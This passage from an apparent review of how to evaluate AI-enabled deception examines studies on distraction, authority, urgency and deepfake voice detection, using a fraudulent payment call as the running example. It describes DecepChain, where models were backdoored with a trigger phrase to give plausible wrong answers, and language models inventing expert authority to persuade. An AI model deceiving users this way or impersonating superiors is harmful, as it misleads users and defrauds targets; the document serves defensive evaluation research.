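Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, then looked at the consequences for decisions. Participants read a report about a criminal defendant in which some statements were labeled as false, then recommended a prison sentence. While reading, some participants also had to watch for the number 5 among digits moving across the screen. Undistracted readers recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they excused it, so they largely ignored what they knew to be false. Distracted readers recommended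 about 11 years and 5.83 years, respectively. A further experiment, which used time pressure instead of the digits and had participants say how much they liked a college student, found the same kind of effect.

The labels told these participants what was false, so they didn't have to detect anything themselves. The results bear most directly on warnings. For example, a clerk who hears in the morning that a supplier's new bank details are fraudulent may remember the details on a busy afternoon but forget the warning.

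Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann raise a serious objection to the theory in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009). They point out that most of the supporting evidence comes from made-up facts, for instance about an imaginary animal called a glark, so people have no knowledge that could contradict a false statement. They argue that people with relevant background knowledge can reject a false claim quickly and with little effort.

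Each position applies to a different part of a fraudulent call. If a caller posing as the finance director claims to be in Singapore, but the clerk saw the director at lunch, the clerk will probably notice the lie even while typing. A new account number is more like a fact about glarks, because nothing in the clerk's memory conflicts with it. An evaluation that tests only one kind of claim could therefore find a large effect of load or none, depending on which kind it tests.

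The newer experiments don't settle the question. Sultan and colleagues set a deadline without a second task and found no shift towards belief. Bago and colleagues added a second task and did find a shift, which fits the theory. But Shevchenko and colleagues also found a shift, in students who had no second task and no time limit.

### When distraction protects the target

Distraction can work against a persuader. In *Distraction can enhance or reduce yielding to propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976), students listened to a message about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen. Some heard strong arguments and others heard weak ones. When the X flashed more often, students agreed more with the weak message and less with the strong one.

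Their explanation is that distraction interrupts whatever the listener would otherwise have been thinking. People who pay attention to a weak argument think of objections, so interrupting them helps the speaker. If the argument is strong, they mostly think of reasons to agree, and interrupting them reduces support for the speaker somewhat.

An evaluator who picks one level of distraction may therefore rank AI models wrongly. Suppose that one model relies on a thin pretext and another builds a detailed case, and that they succeed at these invented rates:

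| | Attentive targets | Distracted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a thin pretext | 10% | 25% |
| Model with a detailed case | 30% | 20% |

The second model looks three times as dangerous as the first when volunteers are attentive, but less dangerous than the first when they are distracted. Averaging over the models would hide this reversal. The overall success rate rises only from 20% to 22.5%, so distraction would seem to hardly matter.

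The strength of an argument here means how convincing it is under scrutiny, so a false claim can have strong arguments behind it. A language model can invent a consistent project history, a plausible invoice and a good reason for the change of bank, but a target who skims the message will miss much of this. By contrast, when a caller just wants a payment to go out today, a clerk who thinks about the request will find almost nothing but reasons to object, so distraction helps the caller. But a clerk who is too busy to take in the request can't carry it out.

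This result concerns agreement with an argument, not the ability to hear that a voice is synthetic.

### Newsreader clones and a memory task

In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) used free software to clone the voices of four British and American newsreaders. They produced clips of 11 to 15 seconds in which the clone read the same words as the real newsreader. Thirty volunteers aged 20 to 36 first heard a sample of each real voice. They then judged 24 clips with nothing else to do, and 24 while watching digits that changed every 0.8 seconds and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. The digit task is a version of the 1-back task, in which people must keep the previous item in memory. The order of the two conditions varied between volunteers.

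Finally, the volunteers judged eight clips that accompanied news footage. The newsreader never appeared in the footage, so it contained no visual sign of a fake.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Audio only | 68% |
| Audio with the digit task | 66% |
| Audio with news footage | 75% |

The two-point difference between the first two conditions was not statistically significant. The study had only thirty participants, and the published spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about seven points to a gain of about four. That range includes the three-point loss that Sultan and colleagues found with 760 people and the loss of about four points that Josephs and colleagues found when viewers of deepfake video had to count odd digits. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a light task severely impairs detection, but it does not show that such a task is harmless.

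The digit task was also easy. Only 11 of the 30 volunteers found the clips harder to judge with the digits than without, while 13 noticed no difference and 6 found them easier. The volunteers watched the digits while listening to the voices, and two tasks that use different senses usually interfere with each other less than two that share one. The viewers in the study by Josephs and colleagues had to look at the digits and the faces at the same time. A clerk who is listening to a voice with one ear and a colleague with the other has a harder job than either group.

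Averages can hide worse performance by some people. With the digit task, the standard deviation in the share of clones each volunteer caught rose from 17 to 24 percentage points. Gohsen and colleagues consider the possibility that a second task helps some people concentrate, which offsets the harm to others in the average. That would matter to a fraudster who can try many targets and needs to fool only the worst listeners. But each volunteer heard only about a dozen clones in each condition, so much of the spread is due to chance.

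The improvement with footage was statistically significant and reflected a gain in sensitivity. In the two audio conditions combined, volunteers caught 63% of clones and accepted 70% of genuine clips, for a d′ of about 0.9. With footage, the figures were 71% and 78%, for a d′ of about 1.3. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that an irrelevant picture may sharpen attention to the sound, as extra stimuli can speed up responses in simpler tasks.

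Practice is another possible explanation, because the footage always came last, after 48 clips of the same four voices. Gohsen and colleagues checked for learning by comparing each person's first and second audio conditions. Accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, which was also not significant. Another rise of that size would have brought accuracy to about 71% by the third condition, accounting for half of the apparent benefit. The footage also came with different clips, which may have been easier. Varying the order and playing the same clips with and without footage would show whether the footage itself helped.

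### Where a time limit comes from

A time limit affects how realistic a test is, but evaluators can easily set it by guesswork. In *DecepChain*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to give wrong answers with plausible working whenever a maths question contained a trigger phrase. They then asked 15 people with technical degrees whether they trusted the working, and gave them 30 seconds for each answer.

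Shen and colleagues call this limit realistic, arguing that users usually judge an answer at a glance and rarely check it. That may well be true, but they cite no measurements of how long users look at answers. The written instructions for raters gave a different limit, 20 seconds, and told them to go with their first instinct.

As a check, five new people rated answers with a limit of three minutes. Averaged over the six sets of questions, the shares of answers that people trusted were:

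| | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 86% | 88% |
| Model manipulated by an older, cruder method | 48% | 64% |
| DecepChain | 72% | 86% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that DecepChain still deceives people who have more time. Oddly, people trusted the deceptive answers more with three minutes than with 30 seconds, and the gap between ordinary and deceptive answers shrank from 13 points to one. Taken at face value, these figures mean the 30-second limit made the deception look weaker than it was.

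Five people are too few to establish this, and they may simply have been more trusting. They also rated the crude manipulation more leniently, even though it leaves nonsense phrases in the working. The task is another problem, because raters had to judge whether the working was coherent, not whether the answer was right, and extra time doesn't help people find errors they weren't asked to look for. A proper comparison would give similar groups different time limits and ask them whether they would rely on the answer.

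Before setting their time limits, Bago et al. and Sultan et al. measured in a pre-test how long people took over the same headlines. This ensured that the limits would hurry people, but it can't show how long anyone spends on a headline outside an experiment.

To justify 30 seconds for chatbot answers, researchers would need records from ordinary use showing how long an answer stays on the screen before the user copies it, acts on it or asks something else, and how this varies with the answer's length and what is at stake. For the clerk, they would need records of the time between receiving a payment request and making the transfer, for both genuine and fraudulent requests, and of any call-backs in between.

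Even good records would be easy to misread. A user who glances at an answer for ten seconds may have had an hour to spare and looked only briefly because they trusted it. They might have looked much longer if something had seemed wrong. An experiment with a ten-second limit removes that option, so it could exaggerate the danger. Hard deadlines suit situations in which time really is limited. Researchers could imitate people who choose to be quick by giving participants a fixed amount of time for a whole session of varied work and letting them divide it as they please. Sultan and colleagues discuss such a time budget, but worry that participants might run short towards the end, which would make decision times vary widely and hard to model.

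Where time does run out, it runs out sooner for some targets than for others, and a single limit represents them badly. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (2016), 20 observers had to match faces at a target pace of one, two or four seconds. Accuracy was worst at one second, which was also the only pace that they struggled to keep. This fits a general pattern in which sensitivity climbs steeply at first and then levels off. Psychologists often describe it with the formula

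d′(t) = λ(1 − e^(−β(t − δ)))

where t is the time available, λ is the highest sensitivity the person can reach, β sets how fast they approach it, and δ is the time that passes before they have any useful evidence.

Because the curve flattens, testing at the average time overstates how well targets detect deception. Suppose λ is 1.5, β is 0.1 per second and δ is zero, and half of the targets have 5 seconds while the other half have 55. Their d′ is 0.59 and 1.49, or 1.04 on average. Testing everyone at the average time of 30 seconds would give a d′ of 1.43 and hide the weaker performance of the hurried half, whom a fraudster would most like to reach. Testing at several time limits, and weighting the results by how often targets face each one, would avoid that error.

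## Authority, urgency and claimed identity

A clerk who has time to phone and check a payment request may still pay a fraudster who seems to be the finance director. The caller's apparent rank gives the clerk a reason to act, whether or not the story behind the request is convincing. Experiments on authority have found some of the largest effects in the psychology of compliance, but mostly when someone with apparent standing gave a direct order that the target couldn't easily check. The effects are smaller or less consistent when authority is only a phrase in an email or a label on a recording.

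### Compliance without belief

A stranger who asks an employee for money has to tell a credible story, but a superior often doesn't, because employees carry out many instructions without hearing the reasons for them. The employee then has to judge whether they may refuse, rather than whether a story is true. That depends on the firm's rules, how the superior treated the last person who refused, and how awkward it would be to ask a senior colleague to prove their identity.

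Ho and colleagues illustrate this with a scripted call in which someone posing as a chief executive asks an employee for an urgent transfer to fund a confidential acquisition. The employee doesn't dispute the story but asks for the usual approval form, and then for a chance to check with the chief financial officer. The caller offers no more evidence, but warns that the deal will collapse and says he is counting on the employee. Ho and colleagues propose that evaluators record whether the speaker has the authority to make the request, which they call act validity, separately from whether the voice or face is synthetic.

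A test that measures only belief will miss part of what authority does. The probability that a clerk pays is

P(pays) = P(believes) × P(pays | believes) + P(doubts) × P(pays | doubts)

Suppose that 40% of clerks believe a caller and 90% of those believers pay. If the caller claims to be from another department, perhaps 10% of the doubters also pay, and the fraud succeeds 42% of the time. If he claims to be the finance director, perhaps half of the doubters pay, and the fraud succeeds 66% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fraud could become much more successful while the share of clerks who believe the caller stays the same.

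People can obey orders without being deceived about who is giving them. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks of increasing strength. The shocks were fake, but the experimenter really was running the study. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of the experiment and found that 43.6% of the 740 volunteers continued to the maximum voltage. Among the factors that affected whether they continued were the experimenter's legitimacy, directiveness and distance from the volunteer, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey.

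High rates of obedience have also been found long after the 1960s. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, report that 36 of 40 people pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts, when their only role was to check a learner's answers. The researchers expected people to obey less if they had first taught the learner, and the results partly confirmed this.

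In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, researchers asked people who had obeyed orders to shock another participant why they obeyed. Of 70 mentions, 31 were of reasons related to science, such as not wanting to bias the study. Others thought it normal to follow an order, or considered the shocks tolerable because the researchers had set them according to pain thresholds. A person could obey for any of these reasons without being deceived about who was in charge.

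A fraudster still needs the clerk to believe the claimed identity to some degree, because a clerk who is certain that the caller is an impostor has no reason to obey. Authority should matter most when the clerk has doubts but thinks the caller might be genuine, since wrongly refusing a real director could have serious consequences. This may help explain the finding by Tu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that people often comply with scam calls despite voicing suspicion.

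### Two telephone studies of nurses

The best-known experiment on orders by telephone took place on real hospital wards. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how Hofling and colleagues had a researcher phone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He said he was Dr Smith from the psychiatry department, whom none of them had met, and asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, but he told the nurse to give a patient 20. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

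The order broke the hospital's rules. Nurses were not supposed to accept medication orders by phone, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the maximum. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses still set out to give it. A hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient, and the drug was a placebo that the researchers had invented.

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the call under different conditions.

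| | Hofling and colleagues, 1966 | Rank and Jacobson, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Unfamiliar "Dr Smith" | Used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Invented, so unfamiliar | Valium, which the nurses knew |
| Help from colleagues | Hard to get during an urgent call | Nurses were free to consult |
| Prepared to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

The samples were small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The 95% confidence interval is about 77% to almost 100% for the earlier study and about 1% to 35% for the later one.

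The nurses in the earlier study were at work and did not know that anyone was testing them, but the study left out two ordinary features of their job. Nurses usually know the drugs they handle and have colleagues to ask. When Rank and Jacobson restored both features in the second study, compliance fell. A test in a realistic setting can therefore exaggerate the danger if it leaves out what people normally use to protect themselves.

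The invented drug kept patients safe, but it also meant that no nurse could know from experience that 20 milligrams was too much. The label was their only evidence, and about half of those who complied told interviewers that they hadn't noticed the overdose. Tests of AI deception can create the same problem by giving volunteers a fictional employer and supplier. The volunteers then lack knowledge that a real clerk may have, such as that the supplier never invoices in March.

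Rank and Jacobson changed the caller, the drug and the access to colleagues at once, so their study can't show which change mattered. JoVE credits the opportunity to discuss the decision with others, which is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. JoVE also cites a study by Krackow and Blass (1995), in which nurses who refused orders felt more personally responsible than those who complied. A caller who promises to sign the form himself may weaken that feeling, although nobody asked the nurses in the 1966 study about responsibility.

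The familiar name is the most puzzling change, because a known doctor should have more authority than a stranger. If it did increase compliance, the other two changes must have lowered it by more than the overall drop. A version with an unknown caller, a familiar drug and no colleagues would help separate these effects, as would the other combinations.

Neither study included legitimate orders from real doctors, so the results give something like a hit rate but no false alarm rate. The 16 nurses who refused the Valium order may have recognised a dangerous dose, or they may have been more willing to refuse doctors in general. A hospital would want nurses to catch dangerous doses, but a nurse who refuses every urgent phone order could also harm patients. The same applies to clerks, because finance directors really do ask for urgent payments. Ho and colleagues therefore want evaluators to pair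 every attack with a matching benign request.

The interviews also suggest that most of the nurses believed the caller, rather than complying without belief. Only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. Of those who complied, about half had missed the overdose, and the rest assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe, despite the label. But the nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and became seriously annoyed when nurses refused, which gave them a reason to comply even if they had doubts.

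More recent simulations suggest that a senior person's mistaken order can still be followed, even with colleagues present. Simply Psychology reports that Delaloye and colleagues (2020) had an actor playing a senior doctor give an incorrect drug order to 48 paediatric resuscitation teams, and 24 teams followed it. This is evidence that access to colleagues is not a reliable safeguard, although a simulated patient faces no real harm. In a simulation by Violato and colleagues (2022), 38 of 59 students directly challenged a senior doctor who kept failing to insert a breathing tube. Students under higher cognitive load challenged him more often, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

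Hofling and colleagues also asked 33 other nurses and student nurses what they would do if they received Dr Smith's call, and 31 said they would refuse. This group came from a different hospital and most were students, so the comparison doesn't show the exact gap between intentions and behaviour. It is still a good reason to distrust any evaluation that describes a fraudulent call and asks volunteers whether they would pay.

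In the 1966 study, a man with an ordinary voice and an invented name persuaded 21 of 22 nurses, so a voice clone could hardly have done better. AI impersonation can add more when the target knows the person being impersonated and would notice the wrong voice, or when the caller has to answer detailed questions. An evaluation that uses only unfamiliar authority figures could find almost no uplift because human callers already succeed so often.

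### Authority and urgency in phishing emails

Phishing experiments use much weaker forms of authority but reach far more people. In *Exploring Susceptibility to Phishing in the Workplace*, Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) analysed nine simulated phishing emails that an organisation had sent to about 62,000 employees. They rated each email for its use of authority and urgency, and found that employees were more likely to click a link when the email contained authority cues.

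Butavicius and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2015 laboratory experiment, in which people judged how safe it was to click on links in genuine and fraudulent emails. They compared authority, scarcity (a limited offer or little time) and social proof (the suggestion that other people have already done what the email asks). Authority was the most effective at making links seem safe. People were best at spotting fraudulent emails that used social proof.

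*Social engineering and organisational dependencies in phishing* reports a much larger workplace experiment, a simulated attack on 56,000 people at a multinational financial organisation. The ranking was different, with social proof working best, followed by authority and then scarcity. De Bona and Paci (2020) found urgency more effective than authority.

These results needn't contradict each other, because a principle can only be tested through particular messages, which also differ in other ways. The attack on the financial organisation used five emails to test three principles, alone and in combination. If the social-proof email was about something everyone at the firm was expecting, that could be why it did best. Sending it to another 50,000 people would give a more precise click rate for that email, but wouldn't establish how well social proof works in other emails. The nine emails that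 Williams and colleagues analysed have the same problem, since they also differed in more than authority and urgency.

Evidence from a smaller workplace suggests why the message matters so much. Greene, Theofanos and Kostick (2018) studied phishing exercises over four and a half years among about 70 staff at a US government research institution. People who clicked noticed different cues from those who didn't, and staff interpreted the same cues differently depending on their work. For example, a demand for prompt payment may look routine to someone who handles invoices but implausible to a chemist who never does.

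The channel can also make a sender more credible. *Less is More* (2020) tested a fraud in which the sender claims to represent a company. The attack succeeded significantly more often in the context of LinkedIn, a professional network, than by ordinary email. The researchers also concluded that adding the sender's contact details and greeting the recipient by name can make a message seem more legitimate. An AI system that drafts thousands of messages can easily add these details to each one, but a test that requires every deceiver to use the same template will not measure that advantage.

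Clicking a link is also a much smaller step than making a payment. An employee may click to find out whether an email is genuine, seeing little risk in doing so, and then stop. The phishing results therefore give researchers reason to test authority and urgency, but they don't show how much either would affect the clerk's decision to transfer money. To measure that, researchers could write many versions of the same payment request, vary only the sender's rank and the deadline, and record whether the recipient completes the transfer.

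### Language models that invent experts

An expert's authority gives people a reason to believe a claim, while a superior's authority gives them a reason to act. Research on language models that use false authority has mostly studied invented experts.

The largest experiment on this is Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Yeo and colleagues derived eight deceptive strategies from 3,360 arguments by four families of models. One, "authority misuse", covers fabricated credentials, quotations out of context and opinions from experts in irrelevant fields. Their example is an argument for AI companions that quotes a Nobel laureate and cites a statement of support from 500 experts, supposedly released by the American Psychological Association.

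Yeo and colleagues then recruited 634 people, of whom 602 remained after attention checks. Each strategy had a group of about 60 people. Another group read arguments that combined three strategies, and a control group read arguments with only factual information. Each person used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with claims on ten fairly unpolarised topics, such as space tourism and laboratory-grown meat. After each rating, they read a 250- to 300-word argument written by Claude Sonnet 4 and rated the claim again. Half of the arguments supported the person's initial view and half opposed it. The researchers counted any movement in the direction of the argument as a success.

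| Strategy | Success when the argument agreed with the person | Success when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation (invented or selective facts) | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation (demanding that opponents prove the claim false) | 28.2% | 57.3% |
| Authority misuse | 27.0% | 39.7% |
| Topic manipulation (attacking a distorted version of the opposing view) | 27.3% | 39.0% |

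Some of the difference between the columns may have little to do with deception. A person who already agrees at 7 out of 7 can't agree more strongly, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. A move towards the middle counts as a success only if the argument opposed the person's original view. These effects can't be the whole explanation, because the other four strategies showed no significant difference, but they make the control group essential.

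Yeo and colleagues report that when the argument opposed the reader's view, only two strategies, information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation, changed opinions significantly more than the factual arguments did. So the experiment didn't establish that invented experts persuade people better than true facts do. With about 60 people in each group, it might have missed a modest effect.

When people explained why they had changed their minds, 34.4% said the output "felt authoritative". That figure covers the whole experiment, so it can't show that the fake experts were responsible. A fluent, confident argument with statistics may seem authoritative without quoting anyone.

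People who knew more about the topic changed their opinions less when an argument opposed those opinions. This was clearest for arguments that relied on invented facts or exploited uncertainty. Knowledge may also have protected the nurses who were familiar with Valium.

Readers in this experiment could reject the Nobel laureate's supposed opinion without disobeying an order or risking their jobs, so the 39.7% success rate is a poor estimate of what a model could achieve by posing as a superior. The experiment also measured only changes of opinion. It shows that models can produce false expertise on request, and gives some idea of how readers respond to it. An evaluation of impersonation would need a target with a job to do, a caller with apparent power over that target, and a consequential action that the target could refuse.

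### Trust cues and synthetic speech

Authority might also make people less likely to notice a fake by making them listen less critically. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) tested this idea in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, using three cues that might raise or lower trust in a recording.

The analysis covered 47 native English speakers in the United States, recruited online. Each heard 20 clips of more than ten seconds with faint background sounds. Five clips were genuine, five were fully synthetic, and ten were genuine recordings with synthetic passages spliced in. The listeners played the part of social media moderators and marked any passages that sounded artificial. They had unlimited time and could replay the clips.

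Some listeners were told in the instructions that the clips came from a groundbreaking communication technology, and others that a malicious actor was targeting the platform's users. Before each clip, listeners saw an image that was either pleasant or unpleasant, depending on their group. A random half of the clips were labelled as coming from "a verified source", regardless of whether they were genuine.

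Erscoi and Kinnunen divided the clips into 0.2-second windows and checked whether listeners had marked each one. Listeners correctly left 96.4% of the windows in genuine clips unmarked, but marked only 8.3% of those in fully synthetic clips. In the spliced clips, they marked 29.3% of the synthetic windows and 11.4% of the genuine ones.

Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the 8.3% as below chance, which is true if chance means 50%, but a listener who marked nothing would score 0% on synthetic clips and 100% on genuine ones. If the 8.3% is a hit rate and the 3.6% of genuine windows that listeners marked is a false alarm rate, d′ (sensitivity) is about 0.4 and c (bias against marking) is about 1.6. Listeners therefore had a slight ability to tell synthetic from genuine speech, but they rarely marked either. They may also have found it strange to mark a whole clip as fake when asked to find suspicious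 passages.

Other results support this reading. When Erscoi and Kinnunen pooled the markings, all five fully synthetic clips came out as partly synthetic, so the listeners as a group had noticed something wrong with each of them. Listeners also gave fully synthetic speech the lowest quality ratings. Erscoi and Kinnunen suggest that people might feel that something is off but comply with an attacker anyway.

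None of the three cues had a significant main effect on detection. The table gives the estimated change in the share of synthetic windows that listeners marked. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors, show how large an effect the study could have missed.

| Comparison | Change in hit rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about a malicious actor instead of praise for a new technology | −1.9 points | −11.3 to +7.5 |
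| Unpleasant instead of pleasant images | +4.0 points | −5.0 to +13.0 |
| No label instead of a "verified source" label | +3.1 points | −1.2 to +7.4 |

The study can rule out very large effects, such as a label that reduces the hit rate by 15 points, but not smaller effects that would matter in practice. Listeners marked only 19.4% of synthetic windows overall, so a label that lowered the hit rate by seven points would have removed more than a third of their hits. The estimate for the label is the most precise because each listener heard clips with and without it. The study compared the instructions and the images across separate groups of listeners, so it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of either only if that effect was about 13 points or larger.

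Listeners' behaviour may have changed even where detection didn't clearly change. They spent 32 seconds less on average on clips with the label, and 33 seconds less after pleasant images, though Erscoi and Kinnunen give no significance tests for either difference. Listeners could replay a clip as often as they liked, so they may have been able to spare that time. A target on a live call hears the voice only once and has less time to spare, so a cue that reduces scrutiny could do more damage there.

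The cues were also very different from a superior's order. The label, in which an institution vouches for the recording, comes closest. The instructions only describe where the clips came from, and the images are meant to change the listener's mood. None of the speakers asked the listeners to do anything. As moderators, the listeners had power over the recordings, whereas the clerk answers to the finance director. Erscoi and Kinnunen add that their task made everyone suspicious, which probably weakened the cues. Their result is therefore weak evidence about authority in a fraudulent call.

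An experiment on orders would need many more people unless the effect was very large. Suppose 47 clerks each made one decision about a payment, with about half receiving the request from a colleague and half from a director. This test would reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more, such as 30% versus 70% compliance. The results of the two nurse studies differed by 84 points, so the gap was clear even with small samples. To detect an increase from 20% to 30%, which would still matter greatly to a bank, researchers would need about 290 people in each group.

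### Twenty-one factors that a test could vary

Authority and urgency are only two of the pressures a deceiver can apply. Masters, Sarkadi, Wallis and McBurney discuss 21 factors that earlier work had linked to deceiving people, in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). In their grouping, five factors mainly help to conceal the truth, six help to create a false belief, and ten trigger quick and poorly considered action. The pressures they mention include trust, ego, guilt, greed, social proof and social compliance, which is probably the closest to obeying a superior.

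The list can help evaluators find conditions they might otherwise forget, but it doesn't show how strong their effects are. Masters and colleagues gathered experts in fields from cybersecurity to marketing and asked them how a computer might represent such factors, so that an AI system could warn people about manipulation. The workshop focused on repetition through several channels and on urgency or scarcity, but didn't test whether either made anyone easier to deceive.

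Masters and colleagues cite evidence that repeating a claim makes it seem truer, with the largest increase after the second exposure. They propose that confirmation from a new source should count for more than another message from the same one. Single-message experiments leave out repetition, but a fraudster could email a clerk about a new supplier, then send a text message, and only then phone. An evaluator could test the effect of repetition by keeping the phone call the same and varying whether the email and text come before it.

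With only two settings each, 21 factors produce more than two million combinations, which is too many to test them all. An evaluator has to select the few that are common in real attacks and likely to change the result, but the list includes no frequencies or effect sizes.

For urgency, the workshop adopted an existing formula:

TP = J × (Tᵣ − Tₐ) / Tᵣ

Here TP is the time pressure a person feels, Tᵣ is the time they need, Tₐ is the time they have, and J converts the result to a rating scale. Masters and colleagues report that a version of this formula fitted 197 people's judgements better than two simpler formulas did. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to get approval and the caller says the bank closes in five, the clerk lacks three-quarters of the time needed. If approval takes six minutes, the shortfall is one-sixth. The same claim therefore puts much less pressure on a clerk whose firm can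 approve payments quickly.

The time available in this formula is the time the target thinks they have. A fraudster can reduce it by giving a clerk a false deadline, even if the clerk actually has until the following week. Unlike the participants in the headline experiments, a clerk who doubts the deadline can wait. Evaluators should therefore treat an enforced time limit and a claim of urgency as separate realism parameters, and record whether targets who hear the claim stop to question it.

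## Targets who are not warned and attacks that are rare

Most of the volunteers in the experiments described so far knew that some of what they heard, saw or read might be fake, and often about half of it was. The clerk gets no such warning, and nearly every payment request the clerk receives is genuine. Both differences should help a deceiver. People who aren't looking for a fake can overlook one they could easily have identified, and people who are looking tend to miss more fakes when fakes are rare. A rise in public suspicion could make deception harder, and it would also make older test results a poor guide to how easily people are deceived now.

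### How the question changes the target

Asking someone whether a voice is real tells them that it might not be. This matters because, according to communication researcher Timothy Levine's *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and until then they don't think about being deceived. Levine considers this a sensible default, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down if everyone checked everything.

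A clerk in the truth-default state believes a caller without considering whether the caller is honest. People in this state correctly believe honest messages and fall for lies (Levine, 2021, *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*). Once an experimenter asks for a verdict, people start to weigh evidence, though they usually still lean towards "honest". Signal detection theory describes only this weighing of evidence, so it doesn't apply to someone who has never thought of fakes and therefore has no criterion for identifying them.

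In *Effects of experimental procedures on lie recognition*, Ito and Morinaga (2016) discuss Levine's argument that instructing participants to judge honesty can act as a "lie prime" and make them suspicious, when their suspicion is what the experiment is supposed to measure. Ito and Morinaga add that thinking about lies may make people expect more lies.

For a target who starts without suspicion, the chance of detection is roughly

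P(detects) = P(becomes suspicious) × P(detects | suspicious)

Asking participants in an experiment whether something is real or fake raises the probability that they suspect deception to about one. The experiment therefore measures how well people detect deception once they suspect it. Its result applies to an unwarned target, such as a clerk, only after something has made that person suspicious.

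Targets who are not warned may discover a deception too late. Levine reports in *Deception and Deception Detection* that people discover most everyday lies afterwards, through a confession or other evidence, and very few by watching the speaker. He also describes a "probing effect", in which seeing someone questioned makes observers more likely to believe that person but no more accurate. Well-chosen questions can improve accuracy. If the probing effect extends to the person asking, a clerk who makes small talk with a fluent AI impersonating a director could become more convinced. Asking about something only the real director knows could expose the fraud. Tests that play recordings can't measure either effect because participants can't question the speaker.

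### Accuracy depends on the share of lies

Even when people do judge honesty, their overall accuracy depends on how many of the messages are lies. Hee Sun Park and Levine express this in a simple model:

overall accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Suppose someone believes 80% of messages and can't tell lies from truths. They are right about 80% of the truths and 20% of the lies. If half the messages are lies, they judge 50% of messages correctly. If a tenth are lies, they judge 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% correctly, although they are no better at telling lies from truths.

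Real averages are less extreme. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of more than 200 studies, in which people correctly judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies. Those figures give a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about 0.18, so people could barely tell lies from truths and leaned towards judging statements true. The table applies the model to these averages and to two invented people.

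| Overall accuracy when the share of lies is | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 80% of messages, with no ability to tell | 50% | 74% | 79% |
| Average person in the meta-analysis | 54% | 60% | 61% |
| Believes everything | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Someone who believes everything scores highest on overall accuracy when lies are rare, even though they miss every lie. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of protection against deception, and a figure from an experiment with one mix of truths and lies can't be carried over to a different mix. Yet *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls the 50–50 split "ubiquitous" in the experiments that Bond and DePaulo analysed.

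*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) tested the model in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. As the model predicts, accuracy changed linearly with the share of lies, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched, and whether they already knew the speaker or not.

The straight-line model assumes that people are equally good at judging each lie however rare lies are. This assumption failed for deepfake video in the experiment by Josephs and colleagues, where viewers caught a far smaller share of the fakes when only 20% of the clips were fake. The model can show how the mix of lies and truths affects average accuracy, but not whether rarity changes the way people judge.

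### A fake voice in a guessing game

Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, tested people who had no reason to think about fake voices. They told 31 people in the Czech Republic that the study was about the usability of voice messages, and asked them to report anything out of the ordinary. A narrator then sent each person five voice messages over WhatsApp, one of which was a synthetic imitation of the narrator's voice. Each message contained three statements about a country, and the person replied by voice to say which one was false.

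Nobody reacted to the fake during the game. One participant asked to hear it again, then answered the question about the country as usual. In a questionnaire afterwards, 13 people mentioned poor sound, but only one (3.2%) described a sign of a deepfake. The researchers then told participants that one message had been fake and asked which it was. Twenty-six people (83.9%) picked only the fake, and four more picked it along with a genuine message.

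The gap between 3.2% and 83.9% overstates the effect of a warning, because the task changed too. Volunteering that a voice sounded synthetic is harder than picking one message out of five, where a guess would be right 20% of the time. Participants could also go back and listen again. With 31 people, the 95% confidence interval for spontaneous detection is wide, from about 0.1% to 17%. Even so, most participants could hear a difference once they listened for one, and almost none had thought of a fake before then.

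Twelve specialists rated the fake only "fair", or 3 out of 5. Some participants may well have noticed its flaws and found an innocent explanation, since about a third said that fraud hadn't occurred to them and that they had expected poor sound. But the researchers had added background noise to all five messages, and they partly blame that noise for the complaints. A second group that heard five genuine messages would have shown how many of the 13 complaints were due to the fake.

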